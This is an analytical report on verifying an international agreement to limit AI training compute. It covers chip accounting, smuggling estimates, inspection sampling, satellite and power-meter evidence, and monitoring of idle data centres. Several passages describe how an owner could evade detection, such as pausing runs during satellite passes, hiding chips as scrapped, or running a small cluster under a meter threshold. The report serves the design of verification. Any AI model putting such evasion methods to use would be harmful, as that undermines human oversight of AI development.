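Chip accounting subtracts the chips with known owners from the number that manufacturers have sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report, using Epoch AI's data, that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster.

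They call these units chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. A million H100-equivalents is about the estimated capacity of the Abilene campus, one of the biggest data centres in the world. Even if the bound is right, it rules out only a secret site larger than that.

The bound is also open to doubt because Epoch AI mostly "traced" chips by dividing up sales using company accounts and analysts' estimates, not by following the chips to their owners. For example, it assigns Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A 10% error in the 15.7 million would be larger than the supposed hidden million. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" category. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data puts the resulting excess at around 1 million H100-equivalents, about the size of the supposed hidden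 cluster.

Chips with a known owner can also be in a data centre that nobody outside knows about. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but not where they are or who uses them. A government that controlled a large company could fill a secret site with chips correctly recorded as that company's.

Smuggling is the best-documented failure of chip accounting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000. The rest depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, for which Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The upper end of the estimate exceeds the million that Koopmanschap and Barten left unaccounted for, but smugglers sold to many buyers, so the largest cluster of smuggled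 chips is probably much smaller.

Chips also spend time in transit and in storage before they are used. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were operating, assuming its usual three-month delay between sale and use. A diverted shipment could go unnoticed for a while among the 4 million that were legitimately waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also does not subtract retired chips, so someone might in future hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped.

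Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the cumulative total grew at the same rate, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. The coverage of Epoch AI's data-centre database implies a matching total, but this is not an independent check, because Epoch AI calculated the coverage from the same sales data. If 5% of the chips are still unaccounted for, the missing amount has grown from one million to two million H100-equivalents.

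Customs records now offer a partial check on location, since they can help estimate each country's share of computing capacity but not which buildings hold the chips. Epoch AI used them, together with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Its ownership data had put Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points. The estimates for China are fairly close, considering their different dates and methods.

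### What inspectors can establish

Inspectors can identify the type of chip by reading the labels on servers, which removes the largest uncertainty in estimates based on cooling equipment. They do not have to examine every chip, and Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples from manufacture to destruction. Ideally, each chip would have an identification number that is hard to fake.

Samples can be surprisingly small when a lot is missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. If an inspector had picked seven of the imported chips at random and asked to see them, the chance that at least one was missing would have been:

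1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)⁷ ≈ 96%

If only 1% of the chips were missing, the inspector would need to pick about 300 to have a 95% chance of noticing. Some of the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites could have been in storage or in transit, so the gap does not prove smuggling. An inspection would still have produced a list of specific chips for the company to account for.

Sampling declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones in another room. To address this, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the layout during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. An inspector who has seen a data hall before its walls are finished is much harder to mislead about its floor plan.

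People who know a site can sometimes answer the same questions without a formal inspection. Epoch AI had counted five ordinary data centres and a tent-like building as part of Meta's Prometheus AI campus. After an industry expert familiar with the project corrected this, the campus's projected final capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

### Combining an image with a power record

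How much an electricity record adds to an image depends on what causes the false alarms. The following example is illustrative, and all its rates are invented. Suppose a region has 10,100 large buildings, of which 100 are undeclared AI data centres. An image classifier flags 90 of the data centres and 5% of the other buildings:

Share of alarms that are correct = 90 ÷ (90 + 500) ≈ 15%

Analysts then obtain electricity records for the 590 flagged buildings. Suppose that 80% of the real data centres have a large, flat load on the grid, and that 10% of the false alarms do:

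Share correct after both tests = 72 ÷ (72 + 50) ≈ 59%

Inspectors who relied on images alone would make between six and seven visits for each data centre they found. If they also used the power records, they would make fewer than two. But they would miss 18 data centres that the classifier had flagged, perhaps because those sites generate their own power.

This calculation assumes that a false alarm is no more likely than any other building to have a flat load. In practice it probably is, because a classifier that looks for chillers and substations will tend to flag bitcoin mines and continuously running factories. If 60% of the false alarms had a flat load, the result would be much worse:

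Share correct after both tests = 72 ÷ (72 + 300) ≈ 19%

The power record now raises the probability by only about four percentage points. Satellite images and meter readings are independent in that a cheat must falsify each separately, but a bitcoin mine can resemble an AI data centre in both. Proof of mining output, or customs and supplier records showing who bought AI servers, would be a better second test for these buildings.

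### When to ask, look again or inspect

Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, starting with a request for clarification and continuing through a focused investigation to more intrusive checks. A new satellite image can come before any of these, because it is cheap, needs no permission and does not warn the owner. One workable set of rules would be:

| Finding | Next step |
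|---|---|
| A permit or company statement conflicts with an older image | A new image |
| The cooling suggests more than 1.4 times the declared IT power | A question to the owner, with a request for meter records |
| An unexplained flat load appears at a building with no visible cooling | A new image, preferably thermal, and then a question |
| Chips are missing from a declared site, in numbers above the compute threshold | An inspection of the site and its delivery records |
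| An image and an independent record both point to undeclared AI computing, and the owner cannot explain them | An inspection |

The cooling estimate should lead only to a request for documents, because Epoch AI's method is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4 in one case out of five. If half of those errors are overestimates, about ten in every hundred honest owners would receive an unnecessary request. That is tolerable, but ten unnecessary inspections would soon lose the agreement some goodwill.

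If verifiers have strong evidence of a hidden cluster, they should request an inspection without asking questions first, because a question gives a cheat time to move chips. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let verifiers demand that an owner switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Abilene campus at $31.2 billion. If the campus's owners had to recover that over five years, each day of a mistaken pause would cost them about $17 million.

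## How to monitor sites that stand idle

An order to switch off an AI cluster is useful only if someone can check that the cluster stays off. This is hard to do from orbit because there is little to see at an idle data centre. Its fans are still and its chillers are cold, as they are in a new building that has no chips yet or is waiting for a grid connection.

An idle site, as defined here, has chips installed that are doing little or no computing. A verifier looking at a building that shows little activity therefore needs to know whether it contains chips and how soon they could start computing.

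### Seven states that look alike

| State | What images may show | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | Cranes, open walls or missing cooling equipment | Sharp images over several weeks |
| Built without chips | A complete exterior and still fans | Delivery records, or an inspection of the racks |
| Awaiting power | A complete exterior, perhaps with an unfinished substation or power line | The utility's connection records, and an inspection to see whether the chips have arrived |
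| Paused between training runs | Cooling equipment that is warm one week and cold the next | Frequent meter readings and the operator's job logs |
| Lightly used | Motion on some fans, or a few warm chillers | Meter readings and job logs |
| Shut down by agreement | Still fans, cold equipment and a few guards' cars | Seals on the switches, meters and inspectors |
| Stripped of chips | The same as a shutdown, perhaps after a period of heavy lorry traffic | Serial numbers checked at the site and wherever the chips went |

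Only an unfinished site is fairly easy to recognise. The other six kinds can all have the same finished exterior, and one campus can contain several of them. A site awaiting power counts as idle only if its chips have been installed.

An idle site without chips would take much longer to start computing than one that still has them. Epoch AI assumes that fitting a finished building with AI servers takes three months, so other states would have some warning. A site that still has its chips could probably restart within days, or within hours if the owner has kept it ready.

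### Documented idle sites

The best-known idle sites are in China. Local sources told MIT Technology Review in March 2025 that up to 80% of the country's new data-centre capacity was unused, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. AIwire (2025) reports that many of the firms and investors had little experience with AI and were after subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. Some were trying to sell their data centres below market rates. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* also cites competition between governments within China, which encouraged speculative building.

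The 80% figure is the top of a range and comes from unnamed sources. It also doesn't separate empty buildings from those full of unused chips, a distinction that would matter a great deal under an AI agreement.

By the summer of 2025 China's state planner was assessing data centres nationwide, and officials wanted a national cloud service to sell their surplus computing, according to W.Media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025), which summarises Reuters reporting. If the Chinese government needed a national survey to find out what its own data centres were doing, foreign analysts are unlikely to know from satellite images. Any list of idle sites could also go out of date quickly, because the cloud service might bring work to some of them. However, combining different makes of chip and sending data over long distances are likely to be difficult, according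 to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*.

Data centres in the United States have been short of power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on the BG2 podcast in the autumn of 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to a power supply. He did not say how many chips there were or where. An estimate based on a data centre's cooling equipment would not include chips in a warehouse. Those chips may not stay idle for long, since an owner can bring in gas turbines, as xAI did in Memphis, instead of waiting for grid power.

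The Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best example of how analysts judge whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The page gives a separate history for each building:

- Building 1 was structurally complete on 24 February 2025. Epoch AI judged it operational on 11 June, when some of its cooling-tower fans showed the coloured traces of motion. Vapour above some of the towers on 5 March 2026 suggested it was still running.
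- Building 4 was also structurally complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers. In March 2026 the towers were in place, but there was no vapour above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI concluded that it was not yet running at full capacity. By 12 May the crane was no longer a concern, some fans were moving and cars were parked outside, and Epoch AI counted the building as operational.
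- Building 2 showed little construction activity by 18 August 2026, and a local government announcement pointed to its completion in late September. Epoch AI expects it to open around 22 December, after three months for installing servers.

Building 4 looked nearly finished for almost 15 months before Epoch AI counted it as operational, so an analyst who added its capacity when the shell was complete would have been more than a year early. Building 2 may be in a similar position in early December 2026, with only some of its servers installed.

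Epoch AI's evidence is better at showing when a building opened than how heavily it is used. Epoch AI counted all of Building 1's estimated capacity once some of the fans were moving, but engineers testing the cooling could also have set them spinning. Epoch AI's page also has no dated observation between June 2025 and March 2026, so the building could have stood idle for months in between.

Some of the racks are probably empty too. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. If Huawei filled the remaining racks with similar chips, the campus's computing power would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100-equivalents, possibly with no change visible from outside. The 76% is an average for the zone, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier.

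### How much power idle servers use

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) directly measured the power drawn by a server with eight H100 chips, including while it was idle. The server was at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The table gives the median power for each condition and the manufacturer's rating.

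| Condition | Power |
|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW |
| Training an image model in small batches | 4.68 kW |
| Training a language model | 7.92 kW |
| Stress test of all processors | 8.43 kW |
| Manufacturer's rating | 10.2 kW |

An idle server therefore used 23% as much power as one training a language model. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar training figure at a larger scale, an average of 7.67 kW per server across 64 servers training a model the size of GPT-3. Its idle figure comes from the same Brookhaven server, so it does not confirm the earlier idle figure.

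A site with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 of these servers. By these measurements, they would use about 96 MW in training, 23 MW when idle and almost nothing when switched off. An inspector could easily distinguish these levels with a power meter, but might not be able to with a thermal image, because an idle site that is switched on still has to get rid of 23 MW of heat, and some of its chillers would be warm.

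Even a meter cannot show that a site drawing 23 MW is idle. The site could draw the same power with about 3,000 of its servers, holding 24,000 chips, training a model at full power and the other 9,500 switched off. Accepting an owner's claim that a switched-on site is idle therefore requires a good deal of trust.

Power is also a poor measure of how much computing a chip does. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) tested two newer Nvidia chips, the B200 and B300, on several kinds of work. The B300 used 95% of its rated power when running a large transformer image model but only 36% when running an older type of image model, probably because it was waiting between many small tasks. A verifier who saw a reading of 36% might think that two-thirds of the chips were idle, when all of them were running a job that suited them badly.

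Chips that serve users are often inactive, but usually only for seconds. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of 756 Nvidia chips at a university every second for 31 days. They looked for periods of at least five seconds in which a program was loaded but the chip did almost nothing. Chips serving users spent 61% of their loaded time in such periods, compared with 13% for chips training models. Across all kinds of work, half of these periods lasted at most nine seconds and 90% at most 44 seconds.

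The researchers also replayed patterns of user requests based on data from commercial services. The chips were inactive 14% to 76% of the time, depending on the service. The replays used one fairly small model and one type of chip, so they show that commercial demand leaves chips inactive some of the time, but not how much of the time at a modern data centre.

Chips continue to draw extra power while a program is loaded but inactive. An L40S chip used about 110 W in this state and about 35 W after the program ended. In a separate test, power was still elevated after 34 minutes of inactivity. Lei and colleagues' energy figures for a B200 chip imply that it uses about 220 W while loaded but inactive, or 22% of the 1,000 W rating that Zand and colleagues report.

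None of this shows how often a whole commercial site is idle. A site that serves many users is probably rarely idle, because thousands of chips do not all run out of requests at once, and the owner can use chips for serving when a training run ends. A site built only for training is more likely to be idle between runs, though its chips may still be running smaller experiments.

Training makes a whole cluster's power draw swing up and down because thousands of chips do the same step at once. Nvidia now sells power supplies with energy storage that smooth out these swings and can cut peak demand from the grid by up to 30%. Smoothing also removes some of the detail that might help a verifier recognise training from a meter outside the building.

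A data centre's grid meter reading can also drop suddenly for reasons other than idling. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes an event in Virginia in 2024, when 1.5 GW of data-centre load left the grid within 82 seconds after a power line fault. In such cases, automatic switches can move a data centre to its backup supply, so the servers may keep working while the grid meter reads zero.

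### Restarting between satellite images

A site can be idle in every available image and still have completed a forbidden training run. Whether this is likely depends on how long the run takes. Suppose that 100,000 H100s train a model with 16-bit arithmetic, in which each chip has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and achieve 40% of that peak:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

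10²⁴ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 25,300 seconds, or about 7 hours

Every tenfold increase in the size of the run takes ten times as long. Now suppose that a satellite passes every five days and has a 50% chance of a clear view each time. A 29-day run spans at least five passes, so the chance of seeing it is:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

With a pass every five days, the chance that one occurs during a 2.9-day run is 58% (2.9 ÷ 5), and the chance that one occurs with a clear view is 29%.

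These run lengths can be compared with the limits on total training operations that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from published proposals. The draft treaty discussed earlier would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre would require a licence above 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷, as would Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

| Total operations | Time on 100,000 H100s | Chance of seeing the run, one pass every 5 days | Chance with a daily pass | Proposed rules at this level |
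|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 7 hours | 3% | 15% | Ban (draft treaty) |
| 10²⁵ | 2.9 days | 29% | 86% | Ban (Al Ramiah), licence (Miotti, Aguirre) |
| 10²⁶ | 29 days | 97% | Over 99% | None |
| 10²⁷ | 293 days | Over 99% | Over 99% | Ban (Miotti, Aguirre) |

Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations at a known site of this size, but they would usually miss a run that broke the draft treaty's limit. The treaty would also require approval for runs above 10²² operations, and this site could complete a run of that size in about four minutes.

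The percentages are optimistic. They assume that any clear view reveals activity, but free 10 m images cannot show moving fans. Long spells of cloud would also lower the chances. A sharp image every five days would cost about $55,000 a year at SkyFi's minimum price, and a thermal image about €83,000 at UP42's.

A larger or more efficient site would be even harder to catch. With ten times as many H100s, close to the estimated capacity of the Abilene campus, the 10²⁶ run would take 2.9 days instead of 29, and the chance of seeing it would fall from 97% to 29%. The type of arithmetic also affects how long the run takes. The treaty's drafters assume 8-bit operations at half of peak speed, which is 2.5 times the speed used in the calculation above. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would finish the run in just under 12 days, and a pass every five days would give a 79% chance of seeing it.

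An owner who knew the satellite's timetable could also pause the training run during each pass. Developers routinely save a model's progress during training, so they can stop and resume without losing much work. Stopping for an hour at every pass would reduce the running time by less than 1%. The cooling equipment might still be warm after an hour, which is a good reason to use thermal images as well as photographs.

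Stopping a run would also take longer than detecting it. With a satellite pass every five days and a 50% chance of cloud each time, the first clear view would come seven and a half days after the start on average. The draft treaty's deadlines for an explanation and for admitting inspectors could add another six days. Even if the treaty's council approved the visit at once, a 29-day run would be almost half complete when the inspectors arrived.

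For shorter runs, inspectors must already be on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that verification teams should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in seven.

### Three ways to count idle capacity

An agreement needs a rule for chips that are present but not working. Consider a state with three sites of 100,000 H100s each. One is training a model, one is switched on but idle, and inspectors continuously verify that the third is switched off. If the agreement limits each state to 250,000 H100s, the state's compliance depends on the rule:

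| Rule | H100s counted | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Count all installed chips | 300,000 | No |
| Count only chips in use | 100,000 | Yes |
| Exempt chips whose shutdown is continuously verified | 200,000 | Yes |

**Counting installed chips** is the easiest rule to check. An owner can't reduce the total by switching off servers before a satellite passes, and verifiers don't have to know how the chips have been used. The count also reflects how quickly an idle site could become dangerous. The draft treaty uses installed chips to define which clusters a state must declare. Its limit is 16 H100-equivalents, working or not, partly because a cluster of that size would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Broken and surplus chips count until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction.

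Epoch AI also counts installed chips, so an agreement that used this rule could compare its declarations with an existing public database.

However, the rule treats a failed investment like a working AI laboratory. Many of the unused Chinese data centres seem to have been built for subsidies, and their owners might struggle to run a large training job. A state would also gain nothing by switching chips off, so it would have less reason to accept a shutdown.

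**Counting only use** fits the purpose of most proposed limits better. A ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations, for example, limits computation, and idle chips perform none. Companies could also keep spare chips for busy periods or wait for a grid connection without using up their country's allowance.

Someone would have to measure use continuously, which satellites can't do. Meters would help, but power can be a poor guide to the amount of computing, as the B300's range from 36% to 95% of rated power shows. A false declaration might also be discovered only after the training run had finished. By then the owner could have copied the trained model to another country, where it would remain even if the site's chips were switched off.

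**Exempting verified shutdowns** would reward a state for switching chips off without forcing it to destroy them. Verifiers would only need to establish that the chips were not running, without looking at the owner's programs or data. A government might accept this at a military site where it would not let foreign inspectors see what the chips were computing.

The draft treaty contains the method for this rule but not the exemption. Under Article VII, owners must power off their chips whenever the technical body decides it can't otherwise be sure the chips aren't doing prohibited work. Inspectors or other approved mechanisms must then continually verify that the chips are off. The chips remain on the state's register throughout. Shutdowns could affect many sites in the treaty's early years, because the drafters think current chips are too insecure for remote monitoring. Until the technology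 improves, they expect verifiers to need either continuous access to a site or a shutdown.

Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from one place. Switching the site back on should also be easy. If the government in the example expelled the inspectors, its counted capacity would rise from 200,000 to 300,000 H100s overnight, and the restarted site could exceed the treaty's training limit in 7 hours. A state could also build up a large exempt reserve over several years and then leave the agreement.

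A mixture of the rules would probably work best. States could count all installed chips towards their total and apply training limits to how the chips are used. Sites with a verified shutdown would be excused from inspections of their computing, which would still give owners a reason to accept the seals. A broken seal would be serious, but it would not change how many chips the state was allowed to own.

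### Closed-down and decommissioned nuclear facilities

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with sites that no longer operate. By March 2023, more than 200 nuclear facilities had shut permanently, according to Wagman's IAEA article *Applying Nuclear Safeguards During Decommissioning*. A country still has obligations after a shutdown, and inspections continue until the IAEA has verified that all nuclear material has gone to a known location and that the owner has removed the essential equipment or made it inoperable.

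The IAEA's model Additional Protocol, the 1997 text that widened its inspectors' access, distinguishes two stages of shutdown. A facility is "closed-down" when it has stopped operating and its nuclear material has been removed, but its essential equipment is still usable. It is "decommissioned" when that equipment has also been removed or no longer works, so the facility can't be used to handle nuclear material. Routine inspections end only when a facility is decommissioned.

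The closest equivalent of nuclear material in a data centre is the chips, and the essential equipment would be the substation, the cooling and the racks. The categories then translate as follows:

| Data centre | Nuclear equivalent | Suggested monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed but switched off | A reactor that is shut down with its fuel still inside | Continuous |
| Chips removed, power and cooling intact | Closed-down | Regular inspections and images |
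| Chips removed, power and cooling removed or disabled | Decommissioned | Occasional images |

By this comparison, a data centre with its chips switched off would not even count as closed-down. The IAEA's practice therefore supports continuous checks on such a site and gives little support for exempting its chips from the total.

Inspectors also have to track whatever leaves the building, as they do under the nuclear rules. When a country moves spent reactor fuel, the IAEA typically installs extra surveillance equipment and reviews the recordings regularly, so that it always knows where the fuel is. An agreement on chips would need something similar, because a data centre stripped of its chips is reassuring only if they have not gone to a secret one. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer, and inspectors could watch the move. These controls would matter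 for idle sites like those in China whose investors wanted to sell.

The comparison with reactors is weaker for decommissioned sites. A dismantled reactor would take years to replace, but a company can refit an empty hall with new chillers and servers in months. It would therefore still be worth taking occasional images of a decommissioned data centre.

### A monitoring schedule

The schedule below is for a site with 100,000 H100s that its owner has agreed to switch off. It uses the draft treaty's notice and reporting periods where they fit. The other intervals are suggestions.

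| When | Check | What should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The day the owner declares the site idle | A sharp image, a thermal image on the first clear night, and a list of chip serial numbers | Equipment or chips that differ from the declaration |
| The same day | Seals on the main switches, and meters on every power supply | A cable or generator without a meter |
| Continuously | Meter readings, and cameras on the seals | A broken seal, a gap in the data or too much power |
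| On random days, five days apart on average | A sharp or thermal image | Moving fans or warm chillers |
| Every 90 days | The serial numbers of 300 randomly chosen chips | Any missing chip |
| 14 days before a restart | Notice from the owner, with a description of the planned work | Any activity before the agreed date |

The new baseline gives analysts a picture of the site with everything switched off, which makes later changes easier to see.

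The meters have to cover generators and batteries as well as the grid connection. They also need an alarm level, since a switched-off site still uses some electricity for lights, pumps and security. One way to set it is to calculate the energy that a forbidden run would need. At 7.67 kW per server, a run of 10²⁴ operations on the site's H100s would use:

12,500 × 7.67 kW × 7 hours ≈ 670 MWh

A run of 10²⁴ operations would use about the same energy if fewer chips worked for longer. A supposedly switched-off site that draws a steady 1 MW would use 670 MWh in 28 days, so under a 1 MW limit the owner could hide such a run by using about 1,000 chips for a month. Under a 0.1 MW limit, the run would take more than nine months. The limit should be lower still if the site has newer chips or the owner could use 8-bit arithmetic, because both reduce the energy needed for each operation.

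This test would not work at a site that was idle but switched on. Drawing 23 MW, such a site would use 670 MWh in 29 hours without doing any useful computing. A meter therefore gives much stronger evidence of a shutdown than of idling, so an agreement should require owners to turn the servers off.

Images taken on random days are slightly less likely to catch a long run than images taken at fixed intervals. If an analyst orders an image on one day in five, chosen at random, and half of the images are cloudy, the chance of a clear view on any day is 10%. The chance of seeing a 29-day run is then 95%, compared with 97% at fixed intervals, and the chance of seeing a 2.9-day run is 26%, compared with 29%. This small loss is worth accepting because the owner can't plan around a random timetable. Analysts should order the images from several satellites, because each one passes at predictable times.

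If the seals and meters work, the images will rarely show anything unusual. They are useful mainly because other states can check the site without relying on the inspectors or on data sent from inside the building. After a few uneventful months, those states could switch to one image a month, and return to one every five days if a meter failed.

Satellite images of an idle site are more useful if the owner has promised 14 days' notice before restarting it. An unannounced restart is then a violation, whatever the chips are computing. Without that promise, a picture of moving fans would lead to a dispute about what the chips were doing. Inspectors can also use the two weeks to prepare for the site's return to ordinary monitoring.

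An inspector has to visit the site and read labels to check that the chips are still there, because a switched-off chip can't transmit its identification number over a network. If 1% of the chips were missing, a sample of 300 would probably reveal it. At this site, 1% is 1,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations elsewhere in 29 days. That is shorter than the gap between quarterly inspections, so cameras at the loading doors would be a sensible addition.

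Some alarms will have innocent causes. Owners need to run pumps and fans occasionally to keep them working, and they test backup generators regularly. From above, a maintenance test could look like the start of a secret training run. The owner should announce each test a day in advance and keep the servers sealed off during the test. If the fans are moving but the meters on the data halls still read almost zero, the inspectors can close the matter without another visit.
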